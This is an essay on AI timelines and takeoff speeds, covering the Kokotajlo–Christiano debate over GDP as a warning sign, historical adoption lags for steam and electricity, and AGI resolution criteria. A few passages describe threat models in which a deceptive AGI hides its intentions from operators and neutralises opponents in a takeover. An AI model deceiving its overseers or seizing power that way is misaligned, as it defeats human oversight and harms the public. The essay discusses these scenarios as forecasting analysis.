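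In the essay, Kokotajlo allows that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth or years afterwards. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that it would probably come before faster growth, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does. He also reported that Christiano still disagreed. Christiano expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions appear. They disagree about whether firms can adopt one generation of AI before developers build the next. If adoption takes three years and a new generation takes one, the economy will always use AI three generations behind the most dangerous systems.

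Another objection is that growth is at least easy to measure. Kokotajlo answers that it is better to define the right thing vaguely than the wrong thing precisely. That works for deciding what to worry about, but a warning sign has to be visible in time, and nobody can observe the point of no return directly. He accepts that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better indicator than growth. Investors pay for profits they expect in the future, so share prices can rise before output does. But interest rates also move share prices, and a secret government project has no share price.

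One reader who commented on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* started forecasting growth and persuasion risks separately. The reader gave about a 20% chance that language models would push annual growth above 20% within ten years, and an 80% chance that risks from AI persuasion would materialise in the same period, for instance by influencing major political outcomes.

### The fork argument

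Kokotajlo also sketches what he calls a fork argument that economic growth is a poor proxy for the point of no return, whether or not the strategically important skills arrive together. If they do, AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, and growth accelerates only after the point of no return, too late to serve as a warning. If they arrive separately, the skills that speed up the economy could come years before or after the ones that cause the point of no return.

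The argument leaves out the possibility that the skills arrive together but slowly. Kokotajlo describes a stage when AI can do everything, but badly and expensively. If that stage lasted ten years, firms would use AI for undemanding work, and economic growth could rise well before any system could overpower a government. The benchmark evidence fits this case at least as well as it fits a sudden jump, because scores on many tests have risen together over several years.

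The conclusion about skills that arrive separately also depends on what the forecaster needs. If the point of no return could come anywhere from five years before faster growth to five years after it, growth figures are useless as a warning. But someone whose forecast runs from 2030 to 2100 would still learn a lot from a reliable date for faster growth.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

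Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from important but limited to far beyond human ability. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days. Christiano instead defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks very powerful AI will transform the economy before incredibly powerful AI arrives.

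The blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually yet have little effect on GDP until it was close to transformative. Christiano replied with a simple case in which AI output triples every year and AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table shows the results with human output held constant.

| Years before AI output equals human output | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output over the next year |
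|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Growth in AI output alone almost doubles total output in the four years before the one-year doubling. Ordinary growth in human output takes the total past double, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the one-year doubling would start when AI output was only an eighth of human output. Growth in AI output would have added only about 12% to the economy over the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

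Even in the slow case, growth figures would give little warning. If human output also grows 3% a year, total growth first exceeds Kokotajlo's 9% in the year that starts three years before AI output equals human output. A finance ministry would have that year's figures about two years before the doubling year began. A point of no return that needed only a few expensive systems could easily have passed by then.

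Christiano is less confident about slow takeoff than his role in the debate suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In the reply about substitution he raised this to 40–50%, with most of that probability on cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He expects people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. This would slow takeoff by his test, and so would the time needed to build computers. But if half of AI labour went into further AI research, progress could speed up while AI was doing the work of millions of people instead of billions. Another commenter thought the benefit of combining people with AI was too small to matter.

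Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that a nearly complete technology will have nearly its full impact. He argues that an AI that could hide only 95% of what its actions mean from its operators would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to get caught, but one that could hide everything would act. He expects world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. His examples show that a small technical improvement can have a sudden large effect, but they don't show how often this happens. Christiano's test would also miss milder cases. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* points out that governments could keep very strong AI out of housing and medicine, and asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists.

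Kokotajlo prefers to judge takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. He counts takeoff as slower if small failures give people a chance to learn, AI systems are diverse, many people are worried about the risks, several projects share the lead, and the world has already become strange. He describes two scenarios in which this definition and Christiano's give different results.

In one scenario, companies take years to deploy profitable AI inventions widely enough to affect world output. Everyone can see the progress and has had plenty of warnings, so takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's definition. A deceptive AGI then neutralises its opponents faster than companies can deploy the earlier inventions. Annual growth later goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, which is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The scenario requires adoption to be slower than a takeover, which Christiano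 doubts.

In the other scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is good at science and at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opposition. It is too expensive to transform the economy, so world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which makes takeoff slow by Christiano's definition but fast by Kokotajlo's.

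At $10,000 an hour, running one copy for 2,000 hours a year costs $20 million, and running a million copies costs $20 trillion, a large share of world output. If the price fell tenfold every year, an hour would cost $10 after three years. Running costs alone would then delay large-scale automation until a few years after the takeover, which is still too late for economic growth to serve as a warning.

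### European conquest before 1700

Kokotajlo gives a historical example of power shifting before growth. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to about 1760, and world growth picked up strongly around 1850. But by 1700, European states already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans from ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thinks it was fairly clear by then that Western powers would dominate the world, and that other peoples could do little to change it. Conquest could also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés took Mexico in two years.

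The precedent shows that a large transfer of power can happen without fast world growth. It is weaker evidence about what a careful observer would have noticed, because Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, roughly three times the rate of the previous five centuries. Someone watching the leading countries could have seen a change that was partly obscured in world totals. Kokotajlo reported that Christiano objected to the precedent, and Kokotajlo took the objection seriously.

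Choosing 1700 also combines many points of no return into one date. The Aztec empire passed its point of no return in the 1520s. European powers conquered most of India after 1750 and most of Africa's interior after 1880, when growth had already accelerated. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

### Forethought's argument about order

T drops out when two effects are compared, so predicting which comes first requires a separate forecast. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that such a forecast would guide action at least as well as an AI timeline does. Early changes affect who has power, what tools people can use and how they think about AI, which in turn affect how later changes turn out. The essay compares three possible trajectories.

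| Trajectory | What happens before AGI | Preparation that looks useful |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads to rapid self-improvement | Prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | AI drives growth in many industries, speeds up research and makes many people redundant | Create legal and technical rules for AI agents, and keep power balanced |
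| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate | Plan for ambitious coordination, and find ways to measure which AI tools are trustworthy |

Even if AGI arrives in 2035 in all three scenarios, the best AI treaty for a diplomat to draft in 2027 depends on which scenario is coming. In the silent explosion, the diplomat would have to rely on today's institutions. In the turbocharged economy, the treaty might have to survive a change of government caused by unemployment. If better tools for reasoning came first, the diplomat could leave some of the hardest terms until governments had AI that helped them reach agreement.

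Forethought then says that people who would rather just focus on AGI are implicitly betting on something close to the silent explosion, or that the same preparations work on every trajectory. The bet could make sense if AGI will arrive too quickly for weaker AI to change much, or if people working on AI risk now can do unusual good in that scenario because so few others would be paying attention.

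Forethought finds neither reason convincing. It argues that current AI seems close to good enough for some important transformations, that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that people can adopt a product quickly once it is good enough. It also doubts that people are well placed to help in a silent explosion, and sees opportunities for unusual influence on other trajectories. The point about jumps is close to Christiano's position, so Yudkowsky's objection to him applies here too.

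A planner can also accept most of Forethought's argument and still concentrate on AGI. Someone who gives the silent explosion a 20% chance, but thinks work on it matters ten times as much as work on the alternatives, would put 2/(2 + 0.8), or 71%, of the weight on it. If they thought it mattered three times as much, they would put 43% of the weight on it. The answer depends heavily on this multiplier, which nobody has measured. Forethought does not call a focus on the silent explosion clearly wrong.

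Forethought thinks people may be able to change the order. For example, funders could speed up AI tools for forecasting and coordination so that governments have them before superintelligence arrives. To judge whether this is realistic, Forethought suggests asking what technology each transformation needs, who is already investing in it, how quickly people would adopt it and whether one technology makes another more likely. It tentatively expects changes in reasoning and coordination to come early, but is more confident that the order matters. If those tools did come early and led governments to slow AI training, AGI itself would arrive later.

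## What past technologies and the record to 2026 show

A planner who knows when an AI capability will arrive still has to estimate how long each of its effects will take. Economic historians have measured these lags for steam power, electricity and other technologies, and most lasted decades. Some effects of AI have taken only weeks, while others are still incomplete after twenty years of work.

### Steam and British growth

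James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) used growth accounting to find out when steam made the most difference to the British economy. This method splits growth in output per worker into contributions from different sources. One source is the increase in steam engines per worker, whose contribution equals the growth in horsepower per worker multiplied by the engines' share of national income. Another is the savings from cheaper steam power. Crafts did the same for railways.

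| Period | Steam engines | Railways | Steam in total (percentage points of growth a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, not much slower than the 5.2% of 1850–1870. But income from steam engines made up only 0.1% of national income in the early period, compared with 1.2% in the later one, so similar growth in horsepower had far less effect on the economy. In total, steam raised output per worker by about 0.4% in the forty years to 1800 and by about 8% in the twenty years after 1850.

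Water remained cheaper than steam for many jobs for a long time. In Britain, steam power did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

Crafts first put the lag between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on productivity at about 80 years, then at about a hundred in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004). Neither figure includes indirect benefits, such as the growth of industrial cities around better engines. Crafts thinks these benefits were larger after 1850, so including them would strengthen the case that steam's effect peaked late.

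### Electric motors in American factories

American factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. By 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machines, according to figures from David (1990), quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David's paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the history of electrification to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

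Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories worked before they had electric motors. A central steam engine turned long iron shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to rows of machines below. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

The first electric motors replaced the steam engine and turned the same shafts. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Manufacturers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work passed between them.

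Most of the gain in productivity came with this last step. David and Wright (1999) found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

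Electricity was only part of the cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labour scarce, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms also had the money to build new plants. Before then, it had rarely paid to scrap an old plant that still worked.

Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. David and Wright compare this to yeast raising a whole loaf, rather than mushrooms coming up in scattered places. Someone in 1900 who forecast that electricity would transform American factories in the 1920s would have been right about nearly all of them. Electrification therefore gives some support to using a single date, provided that the date refers to the technology's effect and covers only one sector. Farm productivity rose by just 14% over the decade, compared with 76% in manufacturing.

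### Adoption lags across countries

Steam and electricity are only two cases, and historians may remember them because they were dramatic. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to mobile phones, in 166 countries since 1820. On average, a country adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, with a median of 35. Comin and Hobijn revised the average to 45 years in the published version (2010).

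The average adoption lag is 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. Differences between technologies explain 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries explain 18%. A forecaster who applied the 47-year average to AI would ignore the differences between technologies, which are the larger source of variation.

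Comin and Hobijn usually couldn't observe the year a country adopted a technology, so they inferred it from the shape of the country's usage curve. They discarded nearly a third of their estimates because these put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

Comin and Hobijn also found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. The lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. At that rate, a technology invented 35 years after one with a 15-year lag would have no lag. They point out that the trend can't continue forever, though it had lasted for 200 years.

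Generative AI almost fits this extrapolation. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO), the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, because people could reach it over the existing internet. Technologies that need their own infrastructure or approval still take much longer. A genetically modified crop, for example, takes an average of 16.5 years to go from discovery to regulatory approval.

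Measured by first use, however, a country with one railway line has adopted railways. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and measured how intensively countries use each one after adopting it. The average adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, but developing economies still used the technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Someone forecasting job losses needs to know how intensively a technology will be used, and the lag to first use is a poor guide to that.

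### The Industrial Revolution as a label

Definitions of transformative AI often use the industrial revolution as their yardstick, but some historians don't regard it as one event. Katigbak's *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants* quotes the economic historian Rondo Cameron, who called the name "grossly misleading", partly because people improved machinery slowly and continuously throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

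Newer growth estimates support Cameron on the pace of change. Economic historians once thought that British productivity growth had jumped from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% between 1800 and 1830. In Crafts's figures, it averaged only 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831 and 0.75% over the next four decades. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) dates the start of English productivity growth to as early as 1600 and estimates its rate at 2% per decade until 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. The essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?* says the gradualists have won the debate.

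Berg and Hudson (1990), in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution*, defended the older view, partly by questioning the data. The figures leave out industries such as engineering, chemicals and food processing, and depend on estimates of how many people worked in each occupation, with error margins as high as 60% even for large groups. Occupational records also missed many of the women and children who made up a growing part of the workforce.

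Their more important objection is that economists were wrong to look for the revolution in growth rates. Papermaking and wool were mechanising but grew slowly, while coal mining grew at a respectable rate using mostly manual methods. A country could therefore change how it made things, who did the work and where they lived without any jump in its growth rate. Contemporaries thought something extraordinary was happening. In 1806, Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the speed of progress in manufacturing "exceeds all credibility".

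The economic historian Joel Mokyr keeps the label for a different reason. Inventions had appeared for centuries, but they were too rare and too narrow to affect overall growth. In Mokyr's view, the Industrial Revolution made technological progress the main source of economic growth. He compares this change to a phase transition, like water turning to steam.

All of these positions are compatible with the label "industrial revolution" being useful on a scale of centuries, since nobody disputes that Britain in 1900 was a different kind of economy from Britain in 1700. The label is much less useful for choosing a year. A Lancashire mill owner who learned in 1800 that an industrial revolution was under way would still not have known whether to replace the waterwheel. Steam power for a textile mill cost about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870. A forecast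 of AI's "industrial revolution" is similarly little help to an employer deciding when to buy AI.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who rejected planning around AGI, set out their full argument about lags in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but took decades to have their full effect. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; people and firms adopt the products; and use spreads through society as organisations, laws and habits change. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce a sudden change in the economy.

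Where errors are dangerous, safety concerns limit how quickly new techniques are adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, because simple models are easier to check. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

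Product development is slow for a related reason. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve by practising, but developing them took more than two decades because a car couldn't practise in heavy traffic until it was safe in light traffic. Office workers, like drivers, know much that isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat this kind of learning in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

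Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that even safe and finished products spread slowly. A study found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. It also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of people within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and their owners may have used them for many more hours than people use AI, so by some measures AI could be spreading more slowly.

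The last step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that when machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. The set of economically valuable tasks therefore keeps changing, and an AGI defined as a system that can do all of them keeps moving further away. They conclude that AI is unlikely to automate a large part of the economy at once, and that its effects will reach different sectors at different times. They think this holds however fast AI methods improve, because they believe both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Much of the argument depends on that last claim, and Kokotajlo's scenarios contradict it by describing a takeover before AI is widely adopted.

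### The reply from the *AI 2027* group

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in response that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can ask a chatbot the same afternoon.

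The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% already used AI to write code. The group concludes that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, and attributes this to its generality. People can consult it much as they would a junior colleague, so they need no special installation or training.

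They also think that average adoption matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they could speed up AI research long before hospitals change their procedures. They accept that factories and robots will take longer, but expect AI to help with the engineering and paperwork.

The two sides' figures are compatible because they measure different things. The AI Futures Project counts people who use AI at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor count hours of use and the systems that institutions have formally installed. If 76% of doctors each consulted a chatbot for two minutes in a ten-hour day, AI would account for about 0.25% of doctors' working time, and each side could cite the same data to support its case.

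Neither figure measures AI's effect. Two minutes could matter a great deal if the chatbot caught a fatal drug interaction, and the AI Futures Project makes a similar point about a government official who might take a tariff formula from a single conversation. But a doctor might spend an hour a day with AI and make the same decisions as before. Showing an effect would require data on patients for medicine and on hiring for employment.

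### Five domains at the end of 2026

Some gaps between what AI might do and what it has done are capability gaps, which developers can close by building better systems, and others are adoption gaps, which would shrink if people used existing systems more. By late 2026, the balance between the two varied greatly by domain.

**Mathematics.** AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and a version that a computer could check was ready the next day (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, October 2026). Adoption hardly delays a result like this, since a theorem needs no customers or permits. But a better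 understanding of prime numbers does not by itself produce goods or replace workers.

**Software work.** Programming has few barriers of either kind. In 2025, the AI Futures Project cited Microsoft's chief executive as saying that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. By the end of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and models often finished tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. AI also did some work that companies had rarely been able to afford. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Verifying a single operating system kernel had once taken 20 person-years. Because programmers can test code easily and undo most mistakes, software is a poor guide to how quickly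 AI will spread in surgery.

The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

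The report lists AI as a possible cause, but the timing makes it doubtful that AI explains the whole gap. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, and even in August 2024 workers used AI for at most 3.5% of work hours. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic could explain some of the decline. But employers can also react before AI is ready. A bank that expects software to do a junior analyst's job next year may stop recruiting analysts this year, and then the lag would be negative.

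Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported the company's own finding that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The robotaxis were giving more than half a million rides a week. But Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total was less than 0.01% of one year's traffic.

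On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The cars could not reliably handle an unusual closure, which is a capability gap for Waymo's engineers to close. There was also an adoption gap, because the cars could already drive on ordinary city streets but most cities didn't have them. Closing that gap takes vehicles, depots and permits.

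**Growth and productivity.** The August 2024 study also estimated that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%. Both ends of that range imply that people produce about a quarter more in each hour they use AI. If that hourly gain stayed the same while use rose from 3.5% to 35% of work hours over five years, the total gain in productivity would rise from 0.875% to 8.75%. Growth would be about 1.6 percentage points a year faster during that period, roughly four times steam's contribution at its peak, even if the AI did not improve. It would still be far below the 20 to 30% growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

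### What the record can decide

The large effects of AI did not all follow as soon as it could do the hardest intellectual work. In the month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, driverless cars were still entering construction closures. Someone who had taken a famous proof as a sign that most jobs were about to disappear would have been badly wrong about the timing.

The record is much weaker evidence about a system that could do everything a human expert can. Lags measured from an invention include the years before the technology was good enough, which in the lag model come before the capability arrives. High-pressure steam engines made economic sense in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s, and steam's largest contribution to growth came in 1850–1870. The lag was somewhere between 10 and 30 years from the boiler, compared with 80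 or 100 years from Watt. American electricity prices also fell substantially only after 1914–1917, and factory productivity took off within about five years.

An AI system that was good and cheap from the start would skip this stage, but some of the delay would remain. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It suggests that the two decades developers spent on driverless cars may mostly reflect how much data their systems needed. A system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would save most of that time, but someone would still have to build the cars, and California would still have to allow them on freeways. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, which societies limit no matter how clever the experimenter is.

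None of the 15 technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data could train its own users, negotiate with a regulator or do research, so their average adoption lag can't show how quickly a technology that could do all of this would spread. Comparing successive generations of AI would be more informative. Suppose one model took three years to reach 10% of the work hours in accountancy, and a much better model also took three years. The accountancy firms would then probably be the source of the delay, and an even stronger system would face it too. If the better model took only six months, the decades-long lags in the historical record would be a poor guide to AI. To distinguish these cases, surveys would have to record which model people use and for how many hours, not just whether they use AI.

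AI laboratories can use a new model in their own research as soon as its training ends, so a result for accountancy firms would not apply to them. For the same reason, figures on slow adoption in hospitals and law firms are poor evidence about how soon AI could speed up AI research.

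## Writing a definition that can be judged

Surveys that tracked the use of successive AI models in accountancy firms would show how quickly the firms adopt AI, but not whether AGI had arrived. A forecast of AGI's arrival needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether and when an event has happened. People who apply the rules to the same facts should reach the same answer, and that answer should address what the forecaster cares about. Most definitions of AGI meet one of these requirements at the expense of the other.

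### Effects, internals and tests

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether a judge would have to examine the system's effects on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests. They think each kind is either too strict or too weak.

Their example of a definition by effects comes from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They think this definition would be very useful if anyone could apply it, but that it describes the state of the world more than the AI system. However capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's job if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients. They call testing for this in a laboratory a category error. No simulation is messy enough to show whether AI could do real jobs, so nobody will know until firms have tried it in them.

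This overstates the difficulty a little. A hospital could ask an AI system and a team of researchers to design the same drug trial, have doctors run both designs under normal supervision, and compare the results. Similar comparisons in a sample of occupations would give a fair estimate of whether AI could do most valuable work. But these comparisons would take years, and the AI would be out of date by the time they finished.

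A definition based on internals depends on whether a system understands causes, plans and picks up new skills as people do. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they use behaviour as a proxy. The best-known proxy is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without the inner qualities the tests were meant to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor set this kind of definition aside because they care about AI's effects, which they expect long before AI is humanlike in every respect.

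Definitions based on test results are the most common and the easiest to apply. But developers can train a system to do well on a known test, so its score may rise without the system becoming more useful.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how hard it is to design a test that settles whether AGI has arrived. In its game-like puzzles, the AI has to work out the rules as it plays. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April 2026 that even the best models scored below 1%. François Chollet, the researcher behind the test, said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with a setup that let it keep notes as it went, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

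The rapid rise in scores that Chollet had described as a warning sign happened, but people still disagreed about what it meant. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers and benchmark creators credited the model's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation instead of general intelligence. Chollet had said beforehand what a rapid rise would mean, so the result is better evidence than a score on a benchmark chosen afterwards. But "rapid improvement" doesn't specify a passing score, so both sides could accept the result and still disagree about AGI.

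### Recognising AGI only in retrospect

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect, because a system's effects depend on what people do with it after its release. They also doubt that people will know AGI when they see it. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that people had different kinds of work in mind, and that the gap between general ability and a useful product varies greatly from one kind to another.

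Their conclusion holds for definitions based on effects, but not for definitions based on a test, which an examiner can mark the same day. A forecast that is judged late can still be useful. In December 2008, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007, so anyone who had forecast a recession by the end of 2007 could then learn that they were right.

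A bigger problem is that hindsight may show whether AGI arrived but not when. In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the writer Robin Sloan, who declared that AGI was here and that nobody would ever know exactly when it had arrived. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about that time, and perhaps to GPT-6 Astra. Bauschard (2026), whose own verdict was "proto-AGI", read this as a claim about history, because OpenAI had not said that it had tested the model for AGI and that the model had passed.

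Sloan's date is at least eight months earlier than Brockman's. If AI were doing most of the world's work by 2045, we could tell from economic statistics that something enormous had happened, but not whether the decisive model was the one released in 2025 or the one released in 2026, because both would have contributed. Someone who forecast in 2015 that AGI would arrive in the 2020s can ignore the difference, which fits Ord's view that such concepts blur near the boundary, but the difference matters to a company whose contract ends on the day AGI arrives.

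### Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

A forecaster can avoid much of this argument by writing a list of tests in advance. Anthony (2020) did so in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posted on the online forecasting platform Metaculus. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* sets out the criteria, which require a single system to pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

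| Test | What the system has to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably met |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns | Probably met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students from images of the exam pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Ability met, training condition hard to check |
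| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn the game from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, last took place in 2019, so a judge would now have to accept a comparable test. A good candidate is a March 2025 study from the University of California San Diego, in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they did actual humans, according to an article by Erika Johnson for the university.

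Winograd schemas test everyday knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know how packing works to see that "it" is the trophy. The 75th percentile in mathematics was a score of 600 out of 800 in 2016, which is easy for models that perform at gold-medal level on olympiad problems. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is harder to check, because developers train models on huge collections of text and outsiders can't count the exam papers in them.

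*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which the player explores an underground pyramid. It rarely rewards the player and often kills them, so a program that learns by trial and error has little to learn from. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger's trial of an OpenAI agent that operates a computer, found that the agent struggled with spatial relationships. The blogger thought the trial concerned a question already "resolved in spirit" in 2020, when GPT-3 handled many language tasks and another program, Agent57, played Atari games, though neither program could do both.

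The criteria rule out such a combination of separate programs. The system has to be "unified", able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market on the same threshold, one trader bet that the threshold would not be met because of this condition and the game.

Judges could disagree about what counts as a unified system. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a future version of o3 that, when asked to play chess, downloads a chess engine and wins. A similar agent could download a program that plays *Montezuma's Revenge* and describe its progress through the rooms. One judge might call that a single system using a tool, and another might call it two systems. The list reduces the need for judgement but doesn't remove it, and under the rules the question's author and two AI experts he chooses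 settle such disputes by majority vote.

In late October 2026, the question was still open, and Metaculus showed a median of September 3, 2027. The middle half of the forecast distribution ran from September 23, 2026 to November 1, 2029. By early December there was no report of a resolution.

The lower end of that range had already passed, but a date in the past is still possible. The official date will be when a qualifying system and its abilities were first publicly described, which could be months before anyone rules on it. GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar puzzle games suggests that some existing model could plausibly pass. But the platform also requires a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers, and a laboratory has little reason to spend time on a 1984 video game. The median is therefore partly a forecast of when somebody will check.

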